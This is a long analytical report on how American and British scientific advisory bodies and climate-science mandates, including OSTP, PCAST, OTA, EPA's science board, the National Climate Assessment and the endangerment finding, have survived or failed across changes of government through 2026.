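John Holdren had far more influence than Hansen but much less job security. A physicist and energy specialist at Harvard, he was President Obama's science adviser and the Senate-confirmed director of OSTP from March 2009 until Obama left office in January 2017, longer than any science adviser before him. He also co-chaired PCAST. OSTP survived his departure because a statute required it, but it had no confirmed director for almost two years, until the meteorologist Kelvin Droegemeier took over in January 2019.

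Most of the climate policy that Holdren worked on has not lasted. In March 2013 PCAST sent Obama a letter on climate strategy, and in June Obama announced a plan that overlapped with much of it, including limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. But he had already promised in February to act if Congress did not, so the letter may have done more to confirm his decision than to shape it. The Supreme Court suspended the resulting power plant rule in February 2016, and Trump's Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repealed it in 2019 before it took effect. Obama joined the Paris climate agreement on his own authority in 2016. Trump left it in 2020, Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

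The policies that Holdren requested in December 2010 have partly survived. He told agencies to write policies against political interference in research and to let their scientists speak to the press, which Hansen had fought for. Trump's first administration left most of these policies alone. In May 2025 Trump's order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* cancelled changes that Biden had made and returned agencies to the policies in force on January 19, 2021, many of which dated from Holdren's instructions. The order also put political appointees, whom the policies were meant to restrain, in charge of handling alleged violations.

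### How three administrations replaced EPA's advisers

In 1978, Congress required EPA to have a Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts who review the science behind the agency's decisions. The board must have at least nine members, and EPA must show it certain proposed rules. But the head of EPA chooses the members, and the law does not protect their seats.

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, Trump's first EPA administrator, barred scientists who held EPA research grants from the agency's advisory committees, arguing that the money compromised their independence. Critics replied that he had not barred people who worked for the industries EPA regulates. Two federal courts ruled against the policy in 2020, mainly because EPA had not properly explained why it was changing its earlier practice, and the agency dropped the policy. By then the administration had appointed most of the board.

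Those appointees were less compliant than either side might have expected. In draft comments released on December 31, 2019, the board found significant weaknesses in the analysis behind the administration's plan to relax greenhouse gas standards for cars. But the board had no power to delay a rule, and EPA issued the weaker standards three months later.

On March 31, 2021, Biden's EPA administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed the whole board of more than 40 people and a separate committee on air pollution. He said he wanted to restore trust in the agency's science after Pruitt's policy. On January 28, 2025, eight days after Trump returned to office, EPA's acting head again dismissed the members of both panels.

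Regan had a better reason for dismissing the board than his successors did, because Pruitt's policy, which courts had found unlawful, had shaped the membership he inherited. But he also made it easier for the next administration to treat a full dismissal as normal. The board's almost fifty-year history did not protect its members in 2025.

### The report that Congress required

The Global Change Research Act of 1990 gave climate scientists a different kind of protection by requiring the government to send the President and Congress an assessment of global change at least every four years. Climate.us' *A response from former USGCRP leaders* (2026) quotes the requirements. Each assessment must evaluate the research programme's findings and their uncertainties, analyse the effects of global change on areas such as farming, energy, water and health, and project major trends for the next 25 to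 100 years. Hundreds of scientists from universities, companies and government write the resulting National Climate Assessment, and the National Academies and the public review the drafts.

Courts can enforce a deadline relatively easily, because a judge can tell whether a report is late without judging the science in it. The first Assessment came out in 2000, so the second was due in 2004. George W. Bush's administration planned a series of narrower reports instead, and environmental groups sued. In August 2007 a federal court in California ruled that the delay was illegal and ordered the government to produce an assessment by the end of May 2008. The government published one that month. A fuller report, which the Congressional Research Service counts as the second National Climate Assessment, followed under Obama in 2009, and the third came out in 2014.

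The fourth National Climate Assessment was begun under Obama but was due under Trump, who had called global warming a hoax. The volume on climate science appeared in November 2017, and the volume on effects in the United States appeared on November 23, 2018, the day after Thanksgiving, when few people were following the news. The second volume warned that climate change could cost some parts of the economy hundreds of billions of dollars a year by the end of the century. Trump said he did not believe it. His press secretary complained that the report relied on the most extreme scenario. Several authors said that nobody in the administration had changed their findings.

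The legal duty explains much of this. Cancelling the report would have broken the law, and the Bush administration had already lost a case on that point. But the duty alone had not made Bush meet his deadline. The 2018 report also appeared because Trump's officials did not try very hard to control it. The Energy Department Climate Working Group's *Summary of Errors in the Fifth National Climate Assessment*, a later draft plan from the group's files, likewise complains that the first Trump administration "declined to correct course".

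The administration did try to intervene at the very end. In November 2020 it removed Michael Kuperberg, the climate scientist who ran the research programme, and soon replaced him with David Legates, a critic of mainstream climate science. About two months later, in January 2021, Droegemeier removed Legates from his White House job after Legates had posted papers disputing climate science under the White House's name without permission. The new administration brought Kuperberg back, and the fifth Assessment came out in November 2023.

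Only one of the five Assessments, the 2018 report, appeared under a president who opposed its conclusions. It is an encouraging example, but a single case is a weak basis for a general rule.

### How the sixth Assessment stopped

The government formally invited contributions to the sixth edition in May 2024. In April 2025 the second Trump administration stopped the work. It cancelled a contract with the consulting firm ICF, and on April 28 it emailed all the authors to release them from their roles. It told them that officials were reconsidering the report's scope under the 1990 Act, so it did not openly reject its legal duty.

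Congress had written the duty into law, but most of the staff who carried it out worked under a contract managed by NASA and could lose their jobs through a single decision at the agency. Government auditors had found in 2022 that the programme's coordinating office had 25 contractors and only three federal employees, on loan from other agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. The programme also had no central budget, although the 15 participating agencies spent more than $4 billion on related research in 2023.

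The authors, most of them volunteers, had even less protection. The Act puts the duty on the government and does not say who must write the report, so the authors could hardly claim a right to finish it. The report was also not late in April 2025. The fifth edition had come out in November 2023, which makes the next one due in November 2027. A lawsuit over delay would probably fail before then, and one filed afterwards could take a long time. In the Bush case, the environmental groups won in 2007, almost three years after the missed deadline. A similar delay would put the ruling after the end of Trump's term.

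The programme's website went offline in the summer of 2025, along with the government's main copies of all five Assessments. Climate.us' *Climate experts respond to the government's plan* (2026) notes that the site's staff put a copy of the fifth edition back online outside the government.

### The Assessment in late 2026

The administration has since moved from stopping the Assessment towards taking it over. In July 2026 it revived the research programme under Matthew Wielicki, a geochemist who often criticises climate science on social media. Waldman (2026) reported in *The administration has a new climate change office* that Wielicki was asking the public on social media what the next edition should include.

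The Climate Working Group's draft gives some idea of what such a takeover could involve. Its writers proposed to rename the report, replace key personnel and have the White House science office approve nominated authors. They also wanted to exclude scenarios with more than 3°C of warming and give more space to the benefits of carbon dioxide, such as faster plant growth. The draft was unfinished, and some margin comments were sceptical. One commenter, who admitted not being an expert on the Assessments, pointed out that they already covered most of what the writers said was missing. Parts of the plan resemble what happened later, but the government has not adopted it as official policy.

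On August 25, 2026, almost three years after the fifth Assessment was published, the White House science office and the research programme proposed amending it to warn that its highest emissions scenarios were implausible. The best known assumes that greenhouse gases will trap an extra 8.5 watts of heat per square metre of the earth's surface by 2100.

The criticism has some merit. SEJ's *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report* (2026) notes that the proposal came after United Nations scientists had called a worst-case scenario implausible. Kopp, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, agrees in *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment* (2026) that the scenario is not a sensible central forecast, and cites projections with a median of 5.1 watts and only a 0.5% chance of exceeding 8.5.

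The fifth Assessment already labels the scenario "Very High", and Kopp still wants the amendment withdrawn. He argues that an unlikely scenario can be useful because engineers and emergency planners routinely prepare for events they do not expect. Simulations with very high emissions also help scientists study 4°C of warming, which could happen with lower emissions if the climate proves more sensitive than expected. Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila (2026) point out in *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study* that the proposal has no matching warning about the most optimistic scenario, which Kopp considers even less likely than the very high one.

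Kopp's objection to the procedure seems even stronger. New research on scenarios belongs in the sixth Assessment, where a full team of authors and reviewers could weigh it. Public comments on the amendment closed on September 9. In October 2026, *The Once and Future National Climate Assessment*, from the podcast America Adapts, still described work on the sixth edition as halted and the changes to the fifth as proposals.

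The legal duty is still in force, and the government may yet meet the 2027 deadline with a report by different people. A court could probably reject a report that left out the subjects listed in the Act, but would find it much harder to reject one that covered them badly.

### How a finding became a duty to regulate

The Clean Air Act gives scientific findings more force than the 1990 Act does. The National Climate Assessment produced under the 1990 Act does not oblige anyone to act on climate change. Section 202 of the Clean Air Act requires EPA to set standards for a pollutant from new vehicles once the administrator judges that it contributes to air pollution that may endanger public health or welfare.

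Environmental groups asked EPA in 1999 to regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act. The agency refused in 2003, and Massachusetts and other states joined the groups in challenging the refusal. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, on April 2, 2007, the Supreme Court held 5–4 that greenhouse gases were air pollutants under the Act. It left EPA to determine whether they were dangerous, but said the agency must decide on scientific grounds and could not refuse because it preferred other policies.

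That ruling did not produce quick action either. EPA staff prepared a finding that the gases were dangerous, and in December 2007 the agency emailed it to the White House budget office. Officials there would not open the message, according to the EPA official who sent it. The Bush administration left office without a decision.

Obama's EPA issued the endangerment finding in December 2009, concluding that six greenhouse gases together endangered health and welfare and that new American vehicles contributed to the problem. The agency relied mainly on published assessments from the UN's climate panel, the National Research Council and the federal research programme, including the second National Climate Assessment. Those assessments summarised evidence and did not recommend regulation. Their influence is still unusually easy to show, because EPA cited them as the scientific basis of its decision.

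EPA set its first greenhouse gas standards for cars in 2010 and later added rules for trucks, power plants, aircraft, and oil and gas wells. A federal appeals court upheld the finding in 2012, and the Supreme Court declined to review that part of the ruling.

The finding survived Trump's first term. Some of his supporters wanted EPA to withdraw it, but the agency weakened the rules instead. Its 2020 car standards required fuel economy to improve by about 1.5% a year instead of about 5%. As long as the finding stood, EPA could weaken the standards but could not easily abolish them.

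### The rescission and the court case

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump ordered EPA to review its endangerment finding. That spring the energy secretary, Chris Wright, recruited John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer to the Climate Working Group. In July EPA cited their sceptical draft report when it proposed to rescind the finding.

More than 85 other scientists, organised by Kopp and the climate scientist Andrew Dessler, quickly published a critique of over 400 pages. A National Academies committee concluded in September that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that the evidence for it had since grown stronger. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists had sued in August over how the department formed the group. Wright dissolved the group in early September, but the two organisations won their case in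 January 2026.

The next month EPA rescinded the finding without relying on the scientific argument. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), published on February 18, gives three main reasons. The agency now reads the Clean Air Act as covering only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. It thinks such far-reaching regulation needs clear authorisation from Congress, which Congress did not give. And it calculates that ending all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would change temperature and sea level by less than the margin of error in measuring them. Administrator Lee Zeldin still had "concerns" about the 2009 science, but EPA did not adopt the scientific argument it had proposed.

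The same rule repealed all federal greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks, starting with those for the 2012 model year. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *Trump Administration Repeals Endangerment Finding* explains that the rule did not itself repeal the limits on power plants and other fixed sources.

The scientists who defended the finding may have persuaded EPA that a fight over the evidence was too risky, and the suit over the working group made its report awkward to cite. A legal argument also has a large advantage for opponents of regulation, because it could bind later administrations. A later administration could have reviewed the evidence and restored a finding rescinded on scientific grounds, but if the Supreme Court agrees that the Clean Air Act gives EPA no power over greenhouse gases from vehicles, none could restore it unless Congress changed the law.

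The 2007 ruling is an obstacle to EPA's argument. The agency relies on newer decisions in which the Court read agencies' powers more narrowly, and none of the five justices in the 2007 majority is still on the Court.

Health and environmental groups challenged the rescission on the day EPA published it, and more than 20 states and many cities later joined the litigation. The case, before the federal appeals court in Washington, has moved slowly. The most detailed public account comes from Francis Menton, a blogger who strongly supports the rescission. Menton (2026) reports in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* that on April 22 the court set dates for preliminary motions but not for the main arguments. One of those motions asked the court to suspend the rescission while the case continued. On July 29 many of the challengers asked for a 30-day pause so that EPA would have to redo its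 calculation about temperature and sea level, which they said it had changed after the public comment period closed.

By mid-August the court had set no timetable for the main arguments, according to Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026). Menton suspects that the challengers want to delay a ruling until a Democratic president might take office in 2029. That is possible, and they do have a reason to prefer a later decision, but they also have an ordinary legal reason to object to an analysis they could not comment on. Delay also leaves the country without the standards in the meantime, because the rescission took effect on April 20.

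The endangerment finding lasted just over sixteen years, including about five under a president who opposed it. The duty in the Clean Air Act protected it well from officials who wanted weaker rules, but not from those who argued that the duty did not apply.

### Why the ozone treaty lasted

Atmospheric scientists had a much better result with the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

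Robert Watson of NASA organised an international assessment by about 150 scientists, which gave the negotiators a shared account of the evidence. Susan Solomon of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration led an expedition to Antarctica in 1986 to find out what was causing the ozone loss. Some of Reagan's officials opposed strict controls on CFCs, and his interior secretary reportedly suggested hats and sunglasses as an alternative. Reagan overruled them. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had fully established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The US Senate approved the treaty 83–0.

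The original Montreal Protocol only required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. Article 6 requires the parties to review their controls at least every four years using the work of expert panels. The parties can then vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up the cuts for chemicals already covered, without negotiating a new treaty. They agreed in 1990 to end CFC use in developed countries by 2000, and in 1992 moved the date to 1996.

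The National Climate Assessment is due every four years, like the ozone panels' assessments, but no decision has to follow it. The ozone panels also work for all the parties to the ozone treaty together, so a new American president cannot dismiss them.

The politics were easier too, because a few companies made most of the world's CFCs and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Replacing fossil fuels affects far more industries and costs far more, so the treaty probably succeeded more because affordable alternatives were available than because of its design.

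Even so, the treaty has survived some hostility and every change of president since Reagan. In 1995, the year Congress closed OTA, the House Republican whip, Tom DeLay, introduced a bill to repeal the American ban on CFCs. The bill failed, and Molina and Rowland shared the Nobel Prize in chemistry that October. In 2016 the parties agreed to amend the treaty to cut hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs but warm the climate. In December 2020 Trump signed a law to phase them down, with support from American manufacturers, and the Senate approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 to 27.

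### Britain's Climate Change Committee

Britain tried to give its climate advisers a permanent legal role. The Climate Change Act of 2008, which the House of Commons passed by 463 votes to 3, requires the government to set legal limits on the country's emissions for each five-year period about twelve years in advance. It also created the Climate Change Committee, made up of a chair and five to eight other experts, to recommend the limits.

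Ministers may reject the committee's recommendation, but they must publish their reasons. The committee reports to Parliament on the government's progress by the end of June each year, and ministers must reply by October 15. These duties make it hard for ministers to reject advice without discussing it in public.

The committee survived the change from Labour to a Conservative-led coalition under David Cameron in 2010, four more Conservative prime ministers, and Labour's return in 2024. Governments set the first six emissions limits at the levels it recommended. In May 2019 it advised that Britain should cut its net emissions to zero by 2050. In June Theresa May's government made that the legal target in place of an 80% cut, and there is evidence that ministers relied on the committee's advice.

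Courts have also enforced the Act. The High Court ruled in 2022, and again in 2024, that the government's plans for meeting the limits were unlawful, partly because ministers had too little information about whether the policies would work. Ministers had to write new plans both times. The Act gives the committee much less control over particular policies. In 2023 Rishi Sunak postponed a ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035 despite the committee's concerns, and Labour later restored the 2030 date.

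The cross-party agreement that produced the Act has since broken down. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal the Act if her party won the next election, which is due by August 2029. She argued that its targets raised energy costs and harmed the economy. May, who had tightened the target six years earlier, called the promise a "catastrophic mistake". Reform UK, which was leading in national polls at the time, also wanted to abandon the 2050 target.

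Repeal would be easier in Britain than in the United States. A government with a reliable majority in the Commons can usually pass such a bill within a year or two, and the House of Lords can only delay it. The 2008 Act has been effective in holding individual ministers to their duties, but it depends on Parliament's continued support for those duties.

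## What was rebuilt after the closures

After Nixon's reorganisation, the White House had no science office of its own for about three years. Congress went seven years without technology assessment after it closed OTA. Both rebuilt part of what they had lost. The replacements have lasted longer than the originals but have generally had less money, and the president's new committee has mattered only when a president took an interest in it.

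### The gap of 1973 to 1976

The administration had promised Guyford Stever, its part-time science adviser during the gap, direct access to the President and classified work. But in August 1974 James Killian, Eisenhower's first science adviser, told a House committee that Stever dealt with no defence matters and reported to the treasury secretary. Stever (2002) recalls in *In War and Peace* that scientific exchanges with the Soviet Union soon absorbed him. Nixon badly wanted these exchanges for diplomatic reasons, so some of the science office's work continued. The independent review of weapons, which had made PSAC valuable to Eisenhower, largely stopped.

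Killian also chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee that wanted a new science council in the White House. He argued against putting the council in the budget office, because good scientists would not want to work there and the council needed equal standing with that office. His example was NASA, which he thought had turned out better because the budget office and the science adviser had designed it as equals. Congress would create the council by law, the Senate would confirm its members, and it would have 25 or 30 professional staff.

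In June 1974 Killian and Philip Handler, the Academy's president, took the proposal to Gerald Ford, then vice president. Ford said that if Congress passed such a bill, he would recommend signing it. Ford became president in August, and within three weeks Handler wrote to Ford's counsel that the president did not need to wait for Congress. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser, sent the counsel more material in September.

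Ford's staff were interested but wary. Clay Whitehead (1974), a White House aide, wrote in a memo that relations with scientists had become "a bit strained since we did away with the Science Adviser". He wanted Ford to meet a wider group than the academic physicists who had dominated such contacts. His list of about twenty names included executives from IBM, Texas Instruments and General Electric.

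Ford sent Congress his own proposal in 1975 and in May 1976 signed the law creating the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Stever became its first director. The Academy deserves a good share of the credit, since Ford had told its leaders he would support a bill. But Congress put a single director in charge instead of the council Killian had wanted.

The director's two roles are hard to combine. As head of an office that Congress created, the director testifies to congressional committees. Most directors have also been assistants to the president, and the advice they give in that role is confidential. Killian had expected this problem and suggested that the council's chairman testify about everything except privileged advice.

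The law gave OSTP more protection than its predecessor had, but not completely secure status. It also set up a President's Committee on Science and Technology, which President Carter abolished in 1977 with a reorganisation plan, the same method Nixon had used. Presidents have not been able to use such plans since 1984. Congress can still punish the office through its budget, as it did when it cut OSTP's funding by a third for 2012 after the office held talks with Chinese officials that a spending law had forbidden.

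### A committee that each president starts again

PSAC, the committee of outside scientists, took longer to replace than the science office. Reagan had a White House Science Council, but it reported to his science adviser. Only in 1990 did George H.W. Bush create a lasting successor that advised the president directly, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST).

Every president since has re-established PCAST, but not always quickly. Thomas and Ambrose (2019) reported that Trump issued his first order reviving it, and named seven members, on October 22, 2019, 33 months after he took office. In his second term he signed the order within days but named nobody until March 2026. PCAST had no members for almost four years of his two terms, longer than the White House went without a science office in the 1970s. Someone relying on an official count of advisory bodies could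 easily miss this gap.

PCAST has also had much less money than PSAC. According to *Public advocates, private advisors*, PSAC spent more than $10 million a year in today's money, while PCAST averaged about $600,000 before 2012. Under Clinton the council was so short of funds that one member, David Shaw, paid for a report on educational technology himself. The Energy Department took over the funding after the 2012 cut to OSTP, and Obama's council had larger budgets.

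The council's output has varied with the president's interest. Obama often attended its meetings, and at the first one he chose pandemics and vaccines from a list of subjects. In eight years, his council produced 36 reports and letters containing 440 recommendations. Trump never met his first council, which produced three reports in about a year. George W. Bush's council had up to 35 members, and its chairmen later wrote that a quarter of them had become inactive.

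### What the 2024 study measured

For *Public advocates, private advisors*, two researchers at Rice University studied PCAST from 1990 to 2023. They drew on 19 interviews with former members, official records and White House archives, and judged the council on four criteria:

- its legal, organisational and financial independence
- the conditions in which members deliberated, such as the council's size, staff and privacy
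- the kind of advice it gave, and to whom
- how much publicity the White House sought for it

The researchers took independence, private discussion and detailed recommendations as signs that PCAST gave officials advice they could use. They took close White House control and heavy publicity as signs that it mainly lent them its prestige. They found that PCAST did both under every president, and that the balance depended on its resources, its leaders and the president's attention.

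The criteria seem reasonable for describing PCAST, but they are a poor measure of its influence, because a council can write detailed recommendations that nobody follows. Privacy is an ambiguous sign of independence, because it lets members speak more freely but also makes it easier for officials to pressure them. The researchers acknowledge that they did not establish how often PCAST's advice became policy, and call for more work on this question.

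The study does name some cases. In 2015 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) recommended that people should be able to buy hearing aids without a prescription. Congress ordered this in a 2017 law, which Trump signed, and the Food and Drug Administration issued the rule in 2022. The rule is still in force and is probably PCAST's strongest example of a lasting policy, although the National Academies recommended much the same in 2016. The study also credits PCAST's 2009 report on swine flu with the creation of a White House directorate for global health security in 2015. That is much less convincing, because the 2014 Ebola epidemic came between the report and the directorate. Trump's first administration dissolved the directorate in 2018.

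### Who sits on PCAST in 2026

Trump named 13 members on March 25, 2026. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, lists them:

- Technology companies: Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD, Michael Dell of Dell, Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle, and Sergey Brin, a former president of Google's parent company
- Nuclear energy companies: Jacob DeWitte of Oklo and Bob Mumgaard of Commonwealth Fusion Systems
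- Investors and other founders: Marc Andreessen, David Friedberg and Fred Ehrsam
- Universities: the physicist John Martinis

Eight of the 15 people who served on Trump's first council were university scientists, and only two were chief executives. Earlier councils had a similar mix. Companies usually sent their heads of research.

Scientific American's headline *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist* is a little unfair, since Su, DeWitte and Mumgaard all have doctorates in engineering or physics. The members' conflicts of interest are a better objection. Huang and Su sell the chips AI companies need, Zuckerberg runs one of those companies and Andreessen invests in others, so much of the council's advice could affect its members' own businesses. PCAST members have long received waivers for such conflicts, but earlier councils had more members without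 business interests to protect. The White House said in March that it would appoint more people, up to a limit of 24.

In another change, both co-chairs are now presidential aides. The 2024 study recommended choosing at least one from outside government, as Clinton, George W. Bush, Obama and Biden all did. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) assigns the positions to the president's science adviser and his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who in March were Michael Kratsios and David Sacks.

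### Technology assessment moves to the auditors

Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), produced 16 technology assessments from 2002 to 2019, about one a year. OTA had averaged more than 30 publications a year. Many of those were background papers and case studies, so the decline was smaller than these figures suggest, but still large.

In 2019, at Congress's direction, GAO brought this work together in a new office for Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. The Congressional Research Service reported that GAO planned to increase the office's staff from 49 analysts to 140, about the size of OTA's permanent staff.

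The same year, the National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit body that studies how government works, advised against reviving OTA in a study for Congress. It interviewed 127 people, including 24 congressional staff but only one serving member of Congress. According to *Study Complicates Campaign to Revive Congressional Technology Office* (Thomas, 2019), the academy concluded that a new OTA would be useful but hard to set up, and that the politics that ended the first one could end the second. It recommended that Congress instead strengthen GAO and the Congressional Research Service, and appoint its own science adviser with a small office.

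Some interviewees doubted that GAO could attract good scientists, or that an "audit culture" suited studies of the future. The panel thought GAO could do the work but would need time to earn a reputation for it. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the panel did not evaluate reviving OTA, because Congress had been building up GAO since 2002. The study is therefore weak evidence that GAO does the job better than OTA.

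Yuri Beckelman, an aide to Representative Mark Takano of California, replied that it was not the panel's job to decide what Congress could defend. He thought an adviser's office would be much harder to protect than an OTA with a board of members of both parties. Congress never created the adviser's office. Beckelman may have been too confident about a bipartisan board, because OTA's board defended the agency in 1995 and lost.

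### The attempts to restore OTA

Rush Holt, a physicist and Democratic representative from New Jersey, led the early attempts to fund OTA again, and the House rejected his amendments in 2011 and 2014. Takano later took over the campaign:

- 2018: The House rejects an amendment to give OTA $2.5 million, by 217 votes to 195.
- 2019: The House passes a spending bill with $6 million for OTA. The Senate's version has nothing for it, and neither does the final law.
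- 2024: Takano asks the House's appropriators for $6 million.
- 2025: Takano and other representatives, 34 in all, ask for $6 million again, without success.
- October 2026: Takano introduces a bill to rebuild OTA as a Congressional Office of Technology. It has three other Democratic sponsors and one Republican, Jay Obernolte of California.

OTA's last full budget was small, at about $22 million, which would be well over $40 million in 2026 prices. Will (2026) reports in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* that the latest bill does not specify any funding.

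The bill is meant to address the old complaint that OTA was slow. The new office would have to answer questions within two weeks, and could borrow scientists and engineers from universities, companies and research groups for up to a year. This would probably win it more support among ordinary members of Congress. But people borrowed for a year could hardly write the kind of studies that took OTA 18 months, and those from companies might have to judge their employers' products. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January.

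The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) argues for reviving the OTA now because AI companies' lobbyists are offering Congress draft bills, and members have few experts of their own to check them. Supporters of the first OTA made a similar argument in the 1960s.

GAO's work has probably made OTA harder to restore. The claim that other agencies can do the same work is stronger than it was in 1995, now that GAO has an office for technology assessment. In 2019, Senate appropriators funded GAO's team but not OTA.

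### GAO's own budget fight

The 2019 study assumed that technology assessment would be safer inside a large, established agency. GAO has since become a political target because of its other work. It has repeatedly found that the Trump administration broke the law by withholding money Congress had approved. The White House replies that GAO has no authority over it because GAO is part of the legislative branch.

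In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted to cut GAO's budget by 49%, or $396.5 million, but the cut did not become law. The committee's chairman, Tom Cole, wanted to curtail what he called the agency's "self-directed, liberal initiatives". *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* (Duffany, 2025), written for a group that wants OTA back, reports that GAO officials warned the cut could eliminate technology assessment.

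The committee tried a smaller cut in 2026. On May 20 it voted 34 to 28 to give GAO $611.9 million. Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026) puts this at $200 million below the current level, a cut of about 25%. On November 12 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released a draft that would raise GAO's budget by nearly 6%, to $860 million (Heller, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*, 2026). The two chambers had not settled the difference by mid-November, and temporary funding was due to run out on December 11.

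The size of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) has helped protect it from closure so far. Members of both parties use its audits, so they would lose far more by closing it than they did by closing the Office of Technology Assessment. But GAO's science office could still lose staff in a dispute unrelated to science, and no law requires GAO to keep the office.

A draft bill from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026*, would give the office a basis in law for ten years and $13.4 million a year. In its summary, the commission says the bill would "appropriate" the money. If that means ten years of guaranteed funding, the office would have a protection that OTA never had. But it may only mean that Congress would be allowed to provide the money each year, as is usual in such bills, and OTA's history shows that this gives little protection.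 In July 2026 the commission was still looking for a sponsor in each chamber, and there is no sign that anyone has introduced the bill since.

### Control of the old and new bodies

| Body | Who appoints | Who sets the agenda | Are reports public? | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSAC | President | President, science adviser and members | A few; the president decided | President |
| OSTP | President, with the Senate's consent | President and director | Some; advice to the president is confidential | Congress |
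| PCAST | President | Science adviser, with other White House staff | Final reports, but not drafts | President |
| OTA | Board of 12 legislators chose the director | Committees asked; the board approved | Mostly, with some classified versions | Congress |
| GAO's science office | Head of GAO | Congress, its committees and the head of GAO | Mostly | Head of GAO, or Congress |

PCAST is nearly as independent in law as PSAC was, since a president could always dismiss either. It is more open because it has to publish its final reports. Presidents have also assigned it the regular reviews of federal nanotechnology and computing research that Congress requires. But PCAST members can propose subjects only with White House approval, and most of their reports have been about how to support research. PSAC spent much more of its time telling presidents which weapons would not work. The White House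 lost most of that advice in 1973, and PCAST did not fully restore it.

When OTA closed, Congress lost a board that gave both parties an equal say in what the office studied. GAO's science office has no such board, so its independence depends heavily on the comptroller general, who heads the whole agency. The president appoints the comptroller general with the Senate's consent for a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove the person early. This unusually strong protection let Gene Dodaro challenge the White House until he retired in 2025. GAO has not had a permanent head since then. Heller reports that Republicans hope to confirm one before Democrats take power in Congress. Whoever gets the job could keep, shrink or close the science office, and could hold the post until the early 2040s.

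## How often posts, bodies and policies survive a change of power

Advisers, their organisations and the policies they influenced have very different survival rates. PSAC lasted about 15 years and OTA about 21, while NASA, which PSAC helped to create, is still operating after 68 years. The easiest political shifts to count are changes of party in the White House or in a chamber of Congress, but counting only these leaves out successions within a party, such as Johnson's in 1963.

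### PSAC's members mostly stayed

The Physics History Network's online reference page *United States. President's Science Advisory Committee* gives the years in which nearly all of PSAC's members served. It lists 17 members for 1960, Eisenhower's last full year in office. Thirteen of them are also listed for 1961, though a few may have left when Kennedy took over that January. The 11 who are still listed for 1962 must have served under both presidents. The pattern is similar for the second change of party: of the 17 members listed for 1968, 16 are also listed for 1969 and 10 for 1970, the year after Nixon's inauguration.

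So about 60% of the members stayed through most of a new president's first year. Some of the others would have left anyway, because PSAC's four-year terms were staggered and about half of them should have run out in any two years. The same list gives the ordinary turnover for comparison:

| Years | Change of president | Members in the first year | Still members in the last year |
|---|---|---|---|
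| 1958 to 1960 | None | 18 | 7 |
| 1960 to 1962 | Eisenhower to Kennedy (new party) | 17 | 11 |
| 1962 to 1964 | Kennedy to Johnson (same party) | 20 | 12 |
| 1964 to 1966 | None | 18 | 8 |
| 1966 to 1968 | None | 17 | 11 |
| 1968 to 1970 | Johnson to Nixon (new party) | 17 | 10 |
| 1970 to 1972 | None | 20 | 10 |

When the president stayed the same, 36 of 73 members (49%) remained after two years. Across the two changes of party, 21 of 34 remained (62%). The difference could easily be chance. The count also omits three members because the list has no dates for them. But there is no sign that Kennedy or Nixon cleared out the previous president's scientists.

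Both presidents did replace the science adviser, who chaired the committee, although Kistiakowsky stayed on as an ordinary member until 1963. The adviser who worked most closely with the president was therefore the most likely to lose the job.

Recent administrations have been much more willing to remove a whole panel at once, as with EPA's science board in 2021 and 2025 and the vaccine committee in 2025. In April 2026 the Trump administration dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation. Congress created the board in 1950. Its members serve staggered six-year terms, an arrangement much like PSAC's. According to OPB's *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing the National Science Foundation* (2026), the board was finishing a report on the state of American science and had planned to meet the following week.

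The White House justified the dismissals by citing *United States v. Arthrex*, a 2021 Supreme Court case that it said raised constitutional questions about a board whose members the Senate does not confirm. The staggered terms did not protect anyone. PSAC's good record probably reflects how presidents behaved in the 1960s more than any protection from its terms.

### Four shifts out of five, but neither body exists

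PSAC survived both changes of party in the White House during its existence, in 1961 and 1969. OTA survived changes of Senate control in 1981 and 1987, but closed after Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections. Together they survived four of five changes of power (80%), though neither body exists today.

Both figures are correct, but the 80% is closer to what someone would want to know before a single election, while the zero is more relevant to someone who hopes an advisory body will still be working in fifty years. The 80% also excludes the end of PSAC, which did not follow a change of party.

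A rate per year avoids some of this trouble. PSAC and OTA operated for about 37 years combined and both ended, a rate of roughly 5% a year. At that rate, half of such bodies would be gone within about 13 years. But with only two endings, the 95% confidence interval for the yearly rate runs from below 1% to almost 20%.

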